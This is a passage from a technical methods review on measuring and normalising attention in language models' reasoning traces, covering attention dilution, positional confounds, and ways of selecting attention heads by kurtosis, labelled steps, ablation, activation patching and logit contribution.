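and a bin of $L$ tokens receives $L/n$. A 200-token prompt has 20% of the attention beside an 800-token trace, but only 2.5% beside a 7,800-token trace. Its uniform ratio is 1 in both cases. *LaPA²* (2025), a paper on controlling long generated texts, calls this effect attention dilution. It derives the same result for the expected share when scores vary but have the same distribution at every position.

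The uniform ratio removes dilution completely only when the average exponentiated scores inside and outside the bin, $a$ and $b$, are equal. If $a$ is five times $b$, lengthening the trace from 800 to 7,800 tokens reduces the prompt's share from 56% to 11% but raises its uniform ratio from 2.8 to 4.5. A researcher could therefore report that attention to the prompt fell, using the share, or rose, using the ratio, although no score changed.

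Comparing odds solves this problem. With $S$ as the bin's share and $M$ as the number of other tokens, the share formula from *From Noise to Diversity* rearranges to

$$\frac{S/(1-S)}{L/M} = \frac{a}{b}$$

The result is 5 for both traces. It stays constant as long as the added text has the same average exponentiated score as the text outside the bin. The formula holds for one query in one head, so researchers should apply it before averaging. If the longer trace contains different kinds of text, such as many restatements of the problem, the odds ratio can change even if the prompt's scores don't.

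Dilution also changes the model's behavior. When the prompt's share of attention falls from 20% to 2.5%, the head's output contains less of the prompt's content. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports that adding a constant to the prompt's scores to offset dilution removed or reversed the model's forgetting of the prompt. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, forgetting began early in training, before sinks appeared, so sinks cannot have started it.

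A prompt keeps its share of attention as the trace grows only if its score advantage grows with the logarithm of the trace's length. In the example, to keep a 20% share alongside a 7,800-token trace, the prompt's average exponentiated score must be 9.75 times the trace's, which corresponds to a score advantage of about 2.3. If the model's scores have a fixed upper limit, the prompt's share must eventually fall.

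*Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* suggests that extra text can affect the answer even when it does not come between a passage and the answer. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and replaced its traces with lists of key insights, averaging 236 tokens. The probability of the correct answer was 0.387 with the insights alone and 0.127 when about 16,700 random tokens came before them, although the insights were still directly before the answer. Dilution could explain the fall, but the random text consisted of strings such as "xq" followed by a number, which may have disrupted the model in other ways.

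Dilution reduces what a head takes from the prompt, so the raw share remains valid alongside a length-corrected measure. A study of long traces should report both the share and the odds ratio.

### Distance from the query

Most current models encode position by rotating each query and key through angles that depend on the token's position. The score between two tokens then depends partly on the distance between them. Su and colleagues note that this can concentrate attention on nearby positions, so a passage can lose attention because the model has written more text after it.

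*Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* measured this loss by adding filler to traces that Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B-it wrote for 60 competition problems. A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, identified five to seven critical insights in each trace, of which about six per problem were usable. The researchers inserted units of a newline and a space at sentence boundaries between each insight and the answer, increasing the distance by 10, 20, 30 or 40%. Ten random arrangements of each amount, plus the original, gave 41 versions per insight.

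For every version, they took the pre-softmax scores between the first answer token and the tokens of the insight, and averaged them over all heads in a layer. They avoided attention weights because the filler would have reduced these through dilution alone. As the filler increased from none to 40%, the average score fell steadily in both models, by 19.2% in the last layer of Qwen3-8B and by 3.3% in the last global-attention layer of Gemma-4-31B-it.

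Attention weights depend on the exponentials of the scores, so the percentage falls in score do not show how much attention the insights lost. A fall of 19.2% from a score of 10 reduces the exponential by 85%, but the same percentage fall from a score of 1 reduces the exponential by 17%. Adding a constant to every score would also change the percentage without changing any attention weight. If the scores of all other tokens had fallen by the same amount as the insight's, the insight's weight relative to them would not have changed.

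The filler leaves the insight and everything before it unchanged, which is a strength of the design. However, it puts long stretches of blank space between the insight and the answer, which can alter the answer token's query as well as its distance from the insight. Putting the same filler before the insight would be a useful comparison, because it would lengthen the context equally without changing that distance.

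The same paper tested whether moving insights closer to the answer improves accuracy. Having the model restate its conclusions three times raised accuracy by an average of 1.65 percentage points across 24 combinations of models and benchmarks, compared with 0.61 points for a prompt to double-check. The gain is consistent with distance from the answer lowering accuracy, but the restatement also repeated the question and asked the model to verify each conclusion, which could help regardless of distance.

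### Matched positions and shuffled text

Filler measures the effect of distance on one passage. To correct a whole profile, researchers need to know how much attention each position would normally receive. The simplest way to estimate this is to match positions, comparing a passage with others at the same distance from the query in the same head. Oskin's baseline for repeated phrases works this way.

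In reasoning traces, though, position and content are correlated. Models often put their conclusions at the end, so the average attention to the last sentence includes attention to conclusions. Dividing by that average would remove some of the extra attention to conclusions that the researcher wants to find.

To separate the effects of position and content, a researcher can shuffle the sentences of a trace, run the model again, and repeat this with many random orders so that each sentence appears both early and late. If a sentence gets high attention wherever it appears, its content is the more likely cause, but if the last sentence gets high attention regardless of which sentence it is, position is more likely.

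However, a shuffled argument no longer makes sense, and shuffling also changes the model's internal vectors for a sentence, which depend on the text before it. A sentence such as "so the total is 12" may receive less attention because the calculation now comes after it. Replacing the trace with random tokens removes its content more thoroughly, but *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks persist in random sequences. Heads that respond to particular content may also behave differently when there is none, so a random baseline could misrepresent them even after researchers exclude the sinks.

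### Exposure under the causal mask

When the query window includes the trace, early text has an advantage because more queries can attend to it. Su and colleagues call this a "cumulative visibility advantage" and list it as one cause of attention sinks.

Adding up all the attention that a token receives gives its column sum. Dividing by the number of queries that can attend to the token gives its column mean. If every query spreads its attention evenly, query $i$ gives each available token $1/i$, so in a context of $n$ tokens the column sum for token $j$ is

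$$\sum_{i=j}^{n}\frac{1}{i} \approx \ln\frac{n}{j}$$

The table shows the results for a context of 4,000 tokens in which no head prefers any token.

| Position of the token | Queries that can attend to it | Column sum | Column mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,901 | 3.69 | 0.095% |
| 1,000 | 3,001 | 1.39 | 0.046% |
| 2,000 | 2,001 | 0.69 | 0.035% |
| 3,900 | 101 | 0.026 | 0.025% |

The column sum at position 100 is more than 140 times the sum at position 3,900. Taking means reduces this ratio to about four. Some difference remains because early queries have fewer tokens to attend to and give each one more weight. Multiplying each weight by $i$ before averaging removes this difference and gives every token a value of 1 when attention is even. This applies the uniform ratio separately to each query.

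Exposure can also affect how researchers identify sinks. Su and colleagues describe a rule that counts a token as a sink if its column sum exceeds the average by a large factor, such as 1,000. The average is always 1, because each query's weights sum to 1, and no column sum can exceed the number of queries. In a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens, therefore, no token could qualify. A factor of 5 would wrongly count the first token in the 4,000-token example as a sink, because its column sum is 8.9 although attention is completely even.

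Restricting the query window to the answer lets the same queries attend to all earlier text, but it cannot show which passages shaped the trace. Studies of the trace, including the search for receiver heads by Bogdan and colleagues, need later sentences as queries. Per-query ratios correct for the number of available tokens, but the average for a late sentence is less reliable because it comes from few queries. These ratios do not correct for distance, and nearby queries make up a larger share of the average for a late sentence than for an early one.

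The advantage of early text in the totals partly reflects real influence. Barbero and colleagues calculate an upper bound on how much a change to one token can affect a later one by multiplying the attention weights along each route between them and adding up the products. Early tokens have more routes to the end of the text. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that models with a causal mask are more sensitive to early tokens, so treating the whole advantage as an error could hide real influence.

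### Layers with limited or unreadable attention

Some layers cannot attend to distant text. In the gpt-oss models, dense layers alternate with layers that attend only within a window of 128 tokens. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on a competition mathematics benchmark, so the window covers less than 1% of such a trace. For an answer token far from the prompt, half the layers give the prompt no attention, regardless of its content. If the prompt's share is 30% in the dense layers, its average over all layers is 15%.

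Using only the dense layers avoids this mechanical reduction. *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* did so for Gemma-4-31B-it, which also combines the two kinds of layer. A dense-only profile still misses information that travels in shorter steps. A windowed layer can copy content to a token about 100 tokens later, and a dense layer can then read it from there. The dense layer's attention counts toward the later token, although the content came from the earlier one.

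Hybrid models present a larger problem, because some of their layers replace softmax attention with linear attention or another recurrent process. These layers keep a state of fixed size and update it at every token. In the simplest form of linear attention, the state is a matrix $H_i$, and the layer computes

$$H_i = H_{i-1} + v_i k_i^T, \qquad r_i = H_i q_i = \sum_{j \le i}(k_j \cdot q_i)\,v_j$$

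The dot products in the last expression resemble attention weights, but they can be negative and don't have to sum to one. A bin's total could be near zero because large positive and negative terms cancel. Many recurrent layers shrink or overwrite parts of the state as they process later tokens, so a token's contribution also depends on everything that came after it.

A profile of a hybrid model covers only its softmax layers. The recurrent layers can carry information from the prompt to a token near the answer, where a softmax layer may pick it up. High attention to that token would then look like reliance on the end of the trace rather than on the prompt. Normalising cannot show what passed through the recurrent layers, and blocking attention to the prompt in the softmax layers would not stop it. Tests that change the input are therefore more important for hybrid models, because deleting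 or changing the prompt text affects both routes.

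## Selecting heads by where they attend

Averaging over all heads can hide a pattern that only a few heads show. Suppose a trace has 144 sentences of equal length, so an even spread gives each one 0.69% of the attention. Suppose also that ten of the model's 1,152 heads each put 40% of their attention on one sentence, and the rest spread theirs evenly. Averaged over all heads, the sentence gets 1.04%, a uniform ratio of 1.5, although its ratio in the ten heads is 58. If the other heads instead attend mostly to nearby text and give the sentence only 0.3%, the average drops to 0.64% and the ratio falls below 1. A researcher would then conclude that the model gives the sentence slightly less attention than an even spread would.

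Selecting heads before combining them avoids this. The selection rules that need the least compute use only the attention weights the researcher already has. They require no further runs of the model, but they give no direct evidence that the selected heads affect the answer.

### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues find receiver heads from each head's average attention between pairs of sentences. For a later sentence $r$, an earlier sentence $s$, and the set $R_s$ of sentences at least four places after $s$, the average for a pair and the column mean are

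$$M^h_{rs} = \frac{1}{|r||s|}\sum_{i \in r}\sum_{j \in s} A^h_{ij}, \qquad c^h_s = \frac{1}{|R_s|}\sum_{r \in R_s} M^h_{rs}$$

Two of the paper's appendices describe leaving out the four nearest sentences, which would make the minimum gap five.

In a receiver head, a few sentences have a much higher column mean $c^h_s$ than the others. The researchers measure this with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few extreme values account for most of the variation. With $m$ sentences and an average column mean of $\bar c^h$, the kurtosis is

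$$K_h = \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_s (c^h_s - \bar c^h)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_s (c^h_s - \bar c^h)^2\right)^2}$$

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Some software subtracts 3 from the result, which does not change the ranking of heads.

For example, two heads could each give ten sentences an average column mean of 0.002. Head A gives one sentence 0.011 and each of the other nine 0.001. In thousandths, the deviations from the average are 9 for the first sentence and −1 for each of the others. The mean squared deviation is 9 and the mean fourth power is 657, so the kurtosis is 657/81, or about 8.1. Head B gives five sentences 0.003 and the other five 0.001. Every deviation is 1 or −1, so the kurtosis is 1.

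Kurtosis does not measure how large the peak is. If head A gave one sentence 0.0021 and the others exactly 0.0020, its kurtosis would still be 8.1. In a real trace the other sentences' scores vary, so a peak this small would rarely stand out. The highest possible kurtosis also rises with the number of sentences. A single peak among 100 otherwise equal sentences gives a kurtosis of 98, so long traces can dominate an average over traces.

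The main experiment used 20 traces from DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 48 layers of 40 heads. The traces cover ten problems that the researchers chose from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, after the model had attempted 1,000 of them ten times each. They left out the part of each trace after which more than 98% of resampled continuations gave the same answer. Each head's score is its kurtosis averaged over the traces. The paper has several versions, and these figures come from the one with appendices A to M, which has no printed version number.

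To test whether the scores were stable, they computed each head's kurtosis separately on each half of the problems. The two sets of scores correlated at .67. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how reliability grows with more data, gives a reliability of about .80 for scores from all ten problems. All ten were math problems, so the ranking of heads could differ for legal or medical questions.

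Receiver heads also tend to concentrate on the same sentences. Among the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis, the average correlation between two heads' column means was 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly selected heads, so much of the agreement is not specific to receiver heads. Correlations between heads with high kurtosis depend heavily on a few sentences. For example, two heads shaped like head A have a correlation of 1 if their peaks fall on the same sentence and −0.11 if they don't.

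The number of heads in the analysis varied. Bogdan and colleagues used the top 16 to compare types of sentence in the Qwen model, 32 in a case study, and 64 to compare the scores with resampling, where they found weak positive agreement. They also used 64 to repeat the sentence comparison on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, because the differences were more pronounced with that number. Choosing the number that gives the clearest result can exaggerate a difference, so it's safer to fix the number in advance or report results for several numbers. The Llama model also had some heads with high kurtosis, but unlike in the Qwen model, they were not more common in later layers.

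The researchers also asked whether receiver heads are specific to reasoning models. They ran the same traces through a base version of Qwen-14B and selected the top 16 heads in each model separately. The highest-scoring sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model, while low-scoring sentences received less. When they repeated the comparison with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they found no difference from its base model, and they call their conclusion "somewhat tenuous". Another problem is that the reasoning model wrote the traces, so the difference may partly reflect the base model processing unfamiliar text. Running text from both models through both models would separate this effect from the effect of training.

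### Removing receiver heads

High kurtosis describes only where a head attends. To test whether receiver heads contribute to correct answers, Bogdan and colleagues removed them and measured accuracy on 32 MATH problems that the intact model solved 10–90% of the time. The model attempted each problem 16 times, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, and an attempt that reached the limit without an answer counted as wrong. (The paper also writes this limit as 2¹⁶, which would be 65,536.)

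For comparison, they removed the same number of other heads from each layer. Matching the number by layer matters because receiver heads are more common in late layers, where removing any heads might have a different effect from removing heads elsewhere.

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
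| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

With 512 heads removed, the difference of 9.6 points was statistically significant (p = .02). It was about as large when the researchers excluded attempts that reached the token limit. With 256 heads removed, the difference was 3.9 points and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but most of the accuracy loss in this experiment comes from removing so many heads of any kind. Removing 512 control heads, 27% of the model's total, lowers accuracy by 26.8 points. The sentence scores come from far fewer heads, between 16 and 64, and removing the top 128, which include all of those, did not reduce accuracy significantly. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that a long trace gives the model many opportunities to correct errors or compensate for missing heads.

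At 512 heads, the control group included some receiver heads, because most heads in some late layers counted as receiver heads and there were too few others to remove. In those layers, the researchers used the heads with the lowest kurtosis as controls. If 60% of a layer's heads were receiver heads, 20% of the layer's heads were in both groups. This overlap would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. The difference could also look larger than it is, because the researchers matched the controls to the receiver heads by layer but not by how much attention they put on sinks. The controls may therefore have included more heads that contribute little to the output.

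### The effect of sentence position

Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations and in Appendix M that a sentence's position confounds its receiver-head score. Dilution lowers a late sentence's column mean, but its closeness to the queries that attend to it raises that mean. In a 120-sentence trace, sentence 100 is about 20 sentences from the end, compared with about 100 for sentence 20. The researchers see no reason for the two effects to cancel out. They report that exploratory analyses gave no sign that position had invalidated their findings, but their only correction is to leave out the nearest sentences.

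Dilution alone can have a large effect. In a trace of 144 equal-length sentences with no prompt before it, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives sentence 10 a column mean 2.2 times that of sentence 100. The kurtosis of its column means is about 4.8, above the normal distribution's 3, without the head favoring any sentence. Two such heads would also have a correlation of 1, so position could explain part of the .45 correlation between random heads. These effects are smaller when a prompt precedes the trace.

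Applying the uniform ratio separately to each query corrects for dilution but not for distance. A simple check is to rank the heads again with these ratios and see whether the top heads change.

### Heads that separate essential from redundant steps

Researchers can use kurtosis to find heads that concentrate on some sentences, whichever those are. If they already know which passages should matter, they can instead select heads that favour those passages. *ATTNPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a training method that shortens reasoning traces. The method looks for "Key-Focus Heads", which attend more to essential reasoning steps than to redundant ones while the model writes its final solution.

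They started with 300 mathematics questions that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answered correctly in at least seven of eight attempts. They avoided harder questions because exploratory steps in those can look redundant but still help the model reach the answer. For each question, they took the correct response of median length and divided its trace into steps at phrases such as "Wait", "First" and "Therefore". Three language models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) labelled each step, and the researchers kept only the steps on which all three agreed. Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) of 0.59 for the 1.5B model's traces and 0.64 for a 7B model's.

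A step's score in one head is the total attention that it receives from the solution, divided by the number of tokens in the step. The researchers then compare every essential step in a trace with every redundant one:

$$\mathrm{SRA}_h = \frac{\text{pairs in which the essential step has the higher score}}{\text{all pairs of one essential and one redundant step}}$$

SRA stands for step ranking accuracy. A trace with three essential and two redundant steps has six essential-redundant pairs, so a head that ranks five of them correctly scores 0.83. A head whose attention is unrelated to the labels would score about 0.5 on average.

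The best head scored 0.95 in the 1.5B model and 0.96 in the 7B model, and a few others exceeded 0.9. These high-scoring heads were mainly in the middle-to-late layers. Most heads scored about 0.5 or less. Averaging the scores of a few good heads helped slightly, but adding more soon stopped helping or made the ranking worse, so averaging over all heads would have hidden much of this signal.

Nie and colleagues selected the best heads and measured their accuracy on the same traces, which favours heads that scored well by luck. But luck alone is not enough to explain scores this high. With 300 traces, even if each trace could score only 0 or 1, the average for a useless head would have a standard error of about 0.03, so the best of several hundred such heads would reach about 0.6.

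More seriously, a head may separate the two kinds of step by something other than importance. Redundant steps are often checks that follow a result, so a head that favours earlier text could score well without distinguishing steps by their content. The researchers also separate passages that begin with words such as "Wait" from the text before them, because these passages often introduce redundant checks. A head could therefore also score well by giving such passages little attention. Ranking steps by position alone, or by their opening words alone, would show how much a head adds.

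The researchers tested the best head on harder problems, from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They took traces that reached correct answers, deleted 30% of the steps, and had the model write a new solution. Deleting the highest-scoring steps reduced the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, while deleting the lowest-scoring steps had little effect. This supports using the scores to identify text the model needs. However, the high-scoring steps may include those that state the answer, and a method that finds only those steps would also pass this test.

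For training, Nie and colleagues averaged the scores from three heads in each model and used them to decide which steps to reward less or penalise less. Averaged over six benchmarks, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 61.8% and its responses became 61% shorter. Most of this improvement did not depend on the heads, since the same training with only a length penalty reached 62.2%. Adding the attention scores made responses another 23% shorter and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. The selected heads are therefore useful for identifying redundancy, but it would take a run with randomly chosen heads to show how much of the benefit depends on the selection.

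The selection also seems to remain stable under further training. The researchers repeated the measurement after 500 and 1,000 steps of training with a length penalty, and the scores across all heads correlated at 0.88 or higher with the original scores. Anyone tracking a model through this kind of training could therefore probably use the same heads throughout.

### Grouping heads by average distance

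Labels are expensive, and a study may not have a particular kind of passage in mind. Heads can also be grouped by how far back they attend. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model, on school mathematics problems. For each head, they computed the average distance between a query and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention:

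$$d_h = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,(i-j)$$

Here $Q$ contains the positions of the response tokens. The researchers then sorted the heads by distance, called the lowest group (for example, the lowest 30%) local and the highest group global, and averaged the attention maps within each group. The local heads mostly attended to text within the current phrase, but attended further back when a new phrase began. The global heads put more attention on a few tokens, such as intermediate results, that many later tokens attended to.

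Attention sinks can distort this measure because the formula includes the first token. At position 1,001, a head that puts 80% of its attention on the first token and 20% on the previous token has an average distance of about 800. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens has an average distance of 500. The first head therefore ranks as more global, although it may be doing almost nothing. In Llama 3.1 8B, where nearly half the heads attend mostly to the first token, a global group of the top 30% could be mostly such heads. Excluding sinks and rescaling the remaining weights before computing the distance would avoid this.

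Like the centroid, the average distance can be the same for a head that splits its attention between near and far tokens and a head that attends to tokens in between.

To measure how much later tokens attend to a given token, Li and colleagues average the attention it receives over the global heads and a limited window of later queries. In their training experiments, the window runs from 10 to 50 tokens later. Except near the end of the response, every token is compared at the same distances, which largely removes the effect of distance that distorts receiver-head scores. But the measure misses a plan that the model returns to several hundred tokens later.

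Li and colleagues compared the global heads with receiver heads on 70 questions and found that peaks in the two groups' scores coincided 60.8% of the time, compared with 22.4% when they shuffled the positions of one set of peaks. They take this as evidence that the two selection methods confirm each other. However, shuffling is a weak comparison because it removes every pattern that heads in general share, such as a preference for certain positions or kinds of token. Bogdan and colleagues reported a .45 correlation between random heads, so two random groups of heads might also coincide far more often than 22.4%. The two groups can also share some heads, which would automatically raise the agreement.

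### Keeping the heads with 90% of the attention to a target

A study may be about attention to one particular part of the context. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, a study of how models count letters, rank heads by how much attention they pay to the letters in the prompt. They keep the smallest set of heads that together account for at least 90% of that attention. If $T_{(1)}$ is the average attention share that the target gets from the top head, $T_{(2)}$ the share from the next, and so on for $H$ heads, the number kept is the smallest $k$ for which

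$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_{(i)} \ge 0.9 \sum_{i=1}^{H} T_{(i)}$$

For example, eight heads might put 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 of their attention on the target. The total is 0.90, so the selected heads must account for at least 0.81. The top three add up to 0.80 and the top four to 0.85, so the rule keeps four. The target's average share is 0.11 over all eight heads and 0.21 over these four.

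The rule adapts to how widely attention to the target is spread among heads, so the researcher does not have to choose the number of heads. But it always selects some heads, even if none favours the target. If 80 heads all gave the target the same small share, the rule would keep 72, so the number kept shows how concentrated the attention is. In the part of the study where models played repeated games, Xue and colleagues recorded five layers of each model. In Qwen3.5-4B, which has 16 heads per layer, the rule kept 15 of the 80 recorded heads, and these accounted for at least 90% of the attention to the letters.

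The 90% threshold is arbitrary, and the result can depend on it. In the example, a threshold of 85% would keep three heads and one of 95% would keep five. A longer target also tends to get more attention from every head, including those that spread their attention evenly, so the rule can keep heads that don't attend to the target in particular. Ranking heads by uniform ratio would avoid this, but could favour heads that put nearly all their attention on a sink.

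Xue and colleagues divided their conversations into two halves, selected heads on each half, and measured those heads' attention on the other half. They used the same heads for answers with and without reasoning, so a difference between the two could not come from a change of heads. However, they selected the heads only on answers with reasoning, so they could have missed heads that attend to the letters mainly in direct answers.

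### Circular selection

If a researcher chooses heads because they attend to a bin, those heads will show attention to that bin. This can happen even when all the heads are alike. Suppose 1,000 heads each put an average of 10% of their attention on a bin, and measuring them on a limited number of traces adds random errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The ten heads with the highest measured shares will average about 15%. Reporting that higher average as a preference for the bin would be circular, because the selection produced it.

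Held-out selection, as Xue and colleagues use it, removes this kind of error. In the example, the same ten heads would average about 10% on new traces. The new traces should come from different problems. Two traces for the same problem share the prompt and often several steps, so an accidental preference for particular wording could appear in both.

When heads really differ in where they attend, those differences will persist on new data. If the true shares in the example had a standard deviation of 2 points and there were no measurement error, the top ten heads would average about 15% on any set of traces. But a researcher could equally have selected heads for a different bin. A model may have ten heads that reliably attend more to the prompt and ten that reliably attend more to the end of the trace. Both groups would pass a held-out test, but each alone would suggest that the answer depended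 on something different.

A fairer comparison is to repeat the whole selection for other bins of the same length at similar positions. If the best heads for the target put 15% of their attention on it, and the best heads for the other bins put 14% on theirs, the target is not unusual. When the selection uses labels, as in Nie and colleagues' work, researchers can shuffle the labels within each trace and select again. They should swap labels only between steps at similar positions, because otherwise a tendency to attend to early text would still look like a tendency to attend to essential steps.

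Whether a result is circular also depends on what the study reports. Selecting heads by kurtosis guarantees that they concentrate on some sentences but does not determine which ones, so if they favour sentences that state a plan, the selection did not produce that result. Similarly, Xue and colleagues selected heads by their total attention to the letters but studied how that attention was divided between early and late letters. In contrast, Nie and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.95, which is the same quantity they used to choose the head.

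Even a preference that is stable on new data and specific to one bin does not show that a head matters. The head may attend to tokens with short value vectors and so move little information. Later layers may not use what it adds, or other heads may supply the same information. For example, the kurtosis of receiver heads is fairly consistent across sets of problems, but removing the 128 with the highest scores did not significantly reduce the model's accuracy.

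## Selecting and weighting heads by their effect on the output

Researchers can measure a head's effect on the answer by changing what the head does and comparing the outputs, or they can estimate the effect without making the change. They can then apply binned attention only to the heads with the largest effects, or keep every head and weight each one by its effect.

### Ablation and backup heads

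The most direct test is to disable one head at a time:

1. Run the model on a set of problems and record an outcome, such as the probability of each correct answer.
2. Replace the head's result with a fixed vector at every position and run the model again.
3. Subtract the new outcome from the original one and average over the problems.
4. Restore the head and repeat the test with the next one.

For Qwen3-8B this takes 1,152 extra runs per problem.

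The fixed vector can be zero or the head's average result over many texts. Suppose one entry of a head's result is always between 9 and 11. Later layers were trained with that entry near 10, so setting it to zero may disrupt them even if the head carries almost no information about the input. Setting it to 10 changes it by at most 1. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) point out in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* that using the average keeps activations in later layers close to their usual range. But the test's outcome depends on which texts are averaged. If they are all geometry problems, the average preserves whatever the head contributes to geometry in general, and the test will miss that contribution.

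Either kind of ablation can make an important head look useless, because another head may do the same work. For example, two heads might both supply a number that the answer needs, and the model might answer correctly with probability 0.9 if at least one of them works and 0.1 if neither does. Ablating each head separately leaves the probability at 0.9, so both heads score zero. Other heads, called backup heads, contribute little until another head fails and then take over its role. Ablating heads in pairs would reveal the effect in this example, but Qwen3-8B has 662,976 pairs. Backup heads may be one reason why Bogdan and colleagues could remove 128 receiver heads without a significant loss of accuracy.

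### Activation patching and deductive reasoning

Activation patching replaces a head's result with the same head's result on a different input. It needs a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt that differ in one detail that changes the correct next token.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every head's result.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the probability of the token that was correct for the clean prompt.
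3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but insert one head's saved result at chosen positions.
4. Measure how far the probability rises.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, average this rise over $N$ pairs of prompts to get a head's effect score:

$$E_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(p_n^{\text{patched}} - p_n^{\text{corrupted}}\right)$$

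If the probability is 0.05 on the corrupted prompt and 0.35 after patching, that pair contributes 0.30. Patching can find heads that ablation misses, since restoring one of two interchangeable heads may be enough to recover the clean token.

The researchers tested four models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on logic puzzles written with letters. Each prompt lists facts (such as A, K and F), rules (such as F and K imply E), and worked examples that search for a proof in a fixed order. At each step the model chooses a premise, decides whether to add another, and chooses a rule. These three decisions accounted for most of the tokens to which the models gave a probability below 0.8, so the researchers built pairs of prompts around them.

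They patched at the changed fact or rule to find heads that pick up the information, and at the token just before the decision to find heads that use it. In all four models, the heads that pick up information were in earlier layers. The scores were very uneven. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an effect of more than 0.30 on the choice of rule, and the highest scores in the Qwen models exceeded 0.12. The researchers then patched connections between pairs of heads. In one Llama circuit, heads in layers 11 and 12 passed the conditions of a rule to a head in layer 19.

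The selection was checked by setting the highest-scoring heads to zero. Removing the heads for all three decisions, about 3% of each model's total, reduced the accuracy of individual reasoning steps on the puzzles to nearly zero. Removing 3% of heads at random reduced accuracy far less. With the selected heads removed, Phi-4's accuracy on two established logic benchmarks fell to 44.6% on ProntoQA, which has two answer options, and 29.2% on ProofWriter, which has three, both close to the accuracy of guessing.

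As in the receiver-head experiment, the comparison group may include more heads that add little to the output. The selected heads also seem to do more than deduction. Removing all three groups lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, substantially more than removing as many random heads, although Nguyen and colleagues call the loss slight in their introduction.

The choice of query window affects which of the two roles can be detected. Attention from the answer tokens can reveal the heads that use a fact at the end, but a head that moved the fact to another position earlier in the text did so outside that window.

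### Heads that raise the score of the answer

Testing every head separately is slow. Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), the method that Gema and colleagues introduce, needs only one pass through the model per example. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, by taking the dot product of the final vector in the residual stream with a vector $u_y$ for that token. A head's result is one of the terms in the residual stream. Apart from a final rescaling, the same dot product therefore gives what the head adds directly to the logit of the answer token $y$. The part that comes from position $j$ is

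$$\phi_{ij} = A_{ij}\; u_y^T W_O v_j$$

For a passage $B$ that contains the needed information, LOCOS adds up these contributions and subtracts what an equally long stretch of the remaining text contributes on average:

$$\sum_{j \in B}\phi_{ij} - \frac{|B|}{n_i - |B|}\sum_{j \notin B}\phi_{ij}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of positions available to query $i$. The head's score is the average over all answer tokens in the examples that the model answers correctly. This is binned attention with a correction for length, but with each weight multiplied by the effect of the corresponding value vector.

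Earlier rules for finding retrieval heads measure how often a head copies tokens from an answer hidden in a long, irrelevant text (*From Interpretability to Performance*, 2026). A copy counts when the token the head attends to most is also the token the model generates. These rules miss heads that attend to one word and raise the logit of another. In an illustration by Gema and colleagues, one head puts 0.30 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but adds nothing to the logit of the correct answer, "Yuki", while a head with a weight of 0.08 adds 1.3 to that logit.

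They compared the rules on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which a model has to understand a passage in a long text to answer, and the answer may share no words with the passage. They disabled the top heads under each rule and used ROUGE-L to measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on 800 new trials. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The two copying columns differ in the data used to find the heads.

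| Heads disabled | LOCOS | Copying rule, copying task | Copying rule, NoLiMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.401 |
| 5 | 0.321 | 0.406 | 0.428 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.292 | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Disabling the 50 LOCOS heads, about 4% of the model's total, also reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs. Performance on simple arithmetic and recall of well-known facts stayed near its original level.

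Unlike the copying rule, LOCOS includes the value vectors and compares the passage with the rest of the text. To separate the effects of these two changes, Gema and colleagues tested a version that kept the comparison but used plain attention weights. Disabling the 50 heads that this version selected in Qwen3-8B reduced the score to 0.148, so much of the improvement over the copying rule came from comparing bins. Measuring the effect on the logit did not lead to a better choice of heads in three other models. The two versions did about equally well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and plain attention did better on Gemma-3-27B. With 20 heads disabled, Gemma-3-27B scored 0.118 when the heads were selected by attention and 0.369 when they were selected by LOCOS.

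A possible objection to the main result is that disabling heads chosen for raising an answer's logit will lower that logit whatever else the heads do. To test this, the researchers disabled heads that raise the logit mainly from text outside the passage, which had about as little effect as disabling random heads. However, they disabled heads in an unusual way, by replacing each head's query with its average over 50 trials. This stops a head from adjusting its attention to the question, but a head that needs no such adjustment, for example because it always attends to the previous token, would keep working.

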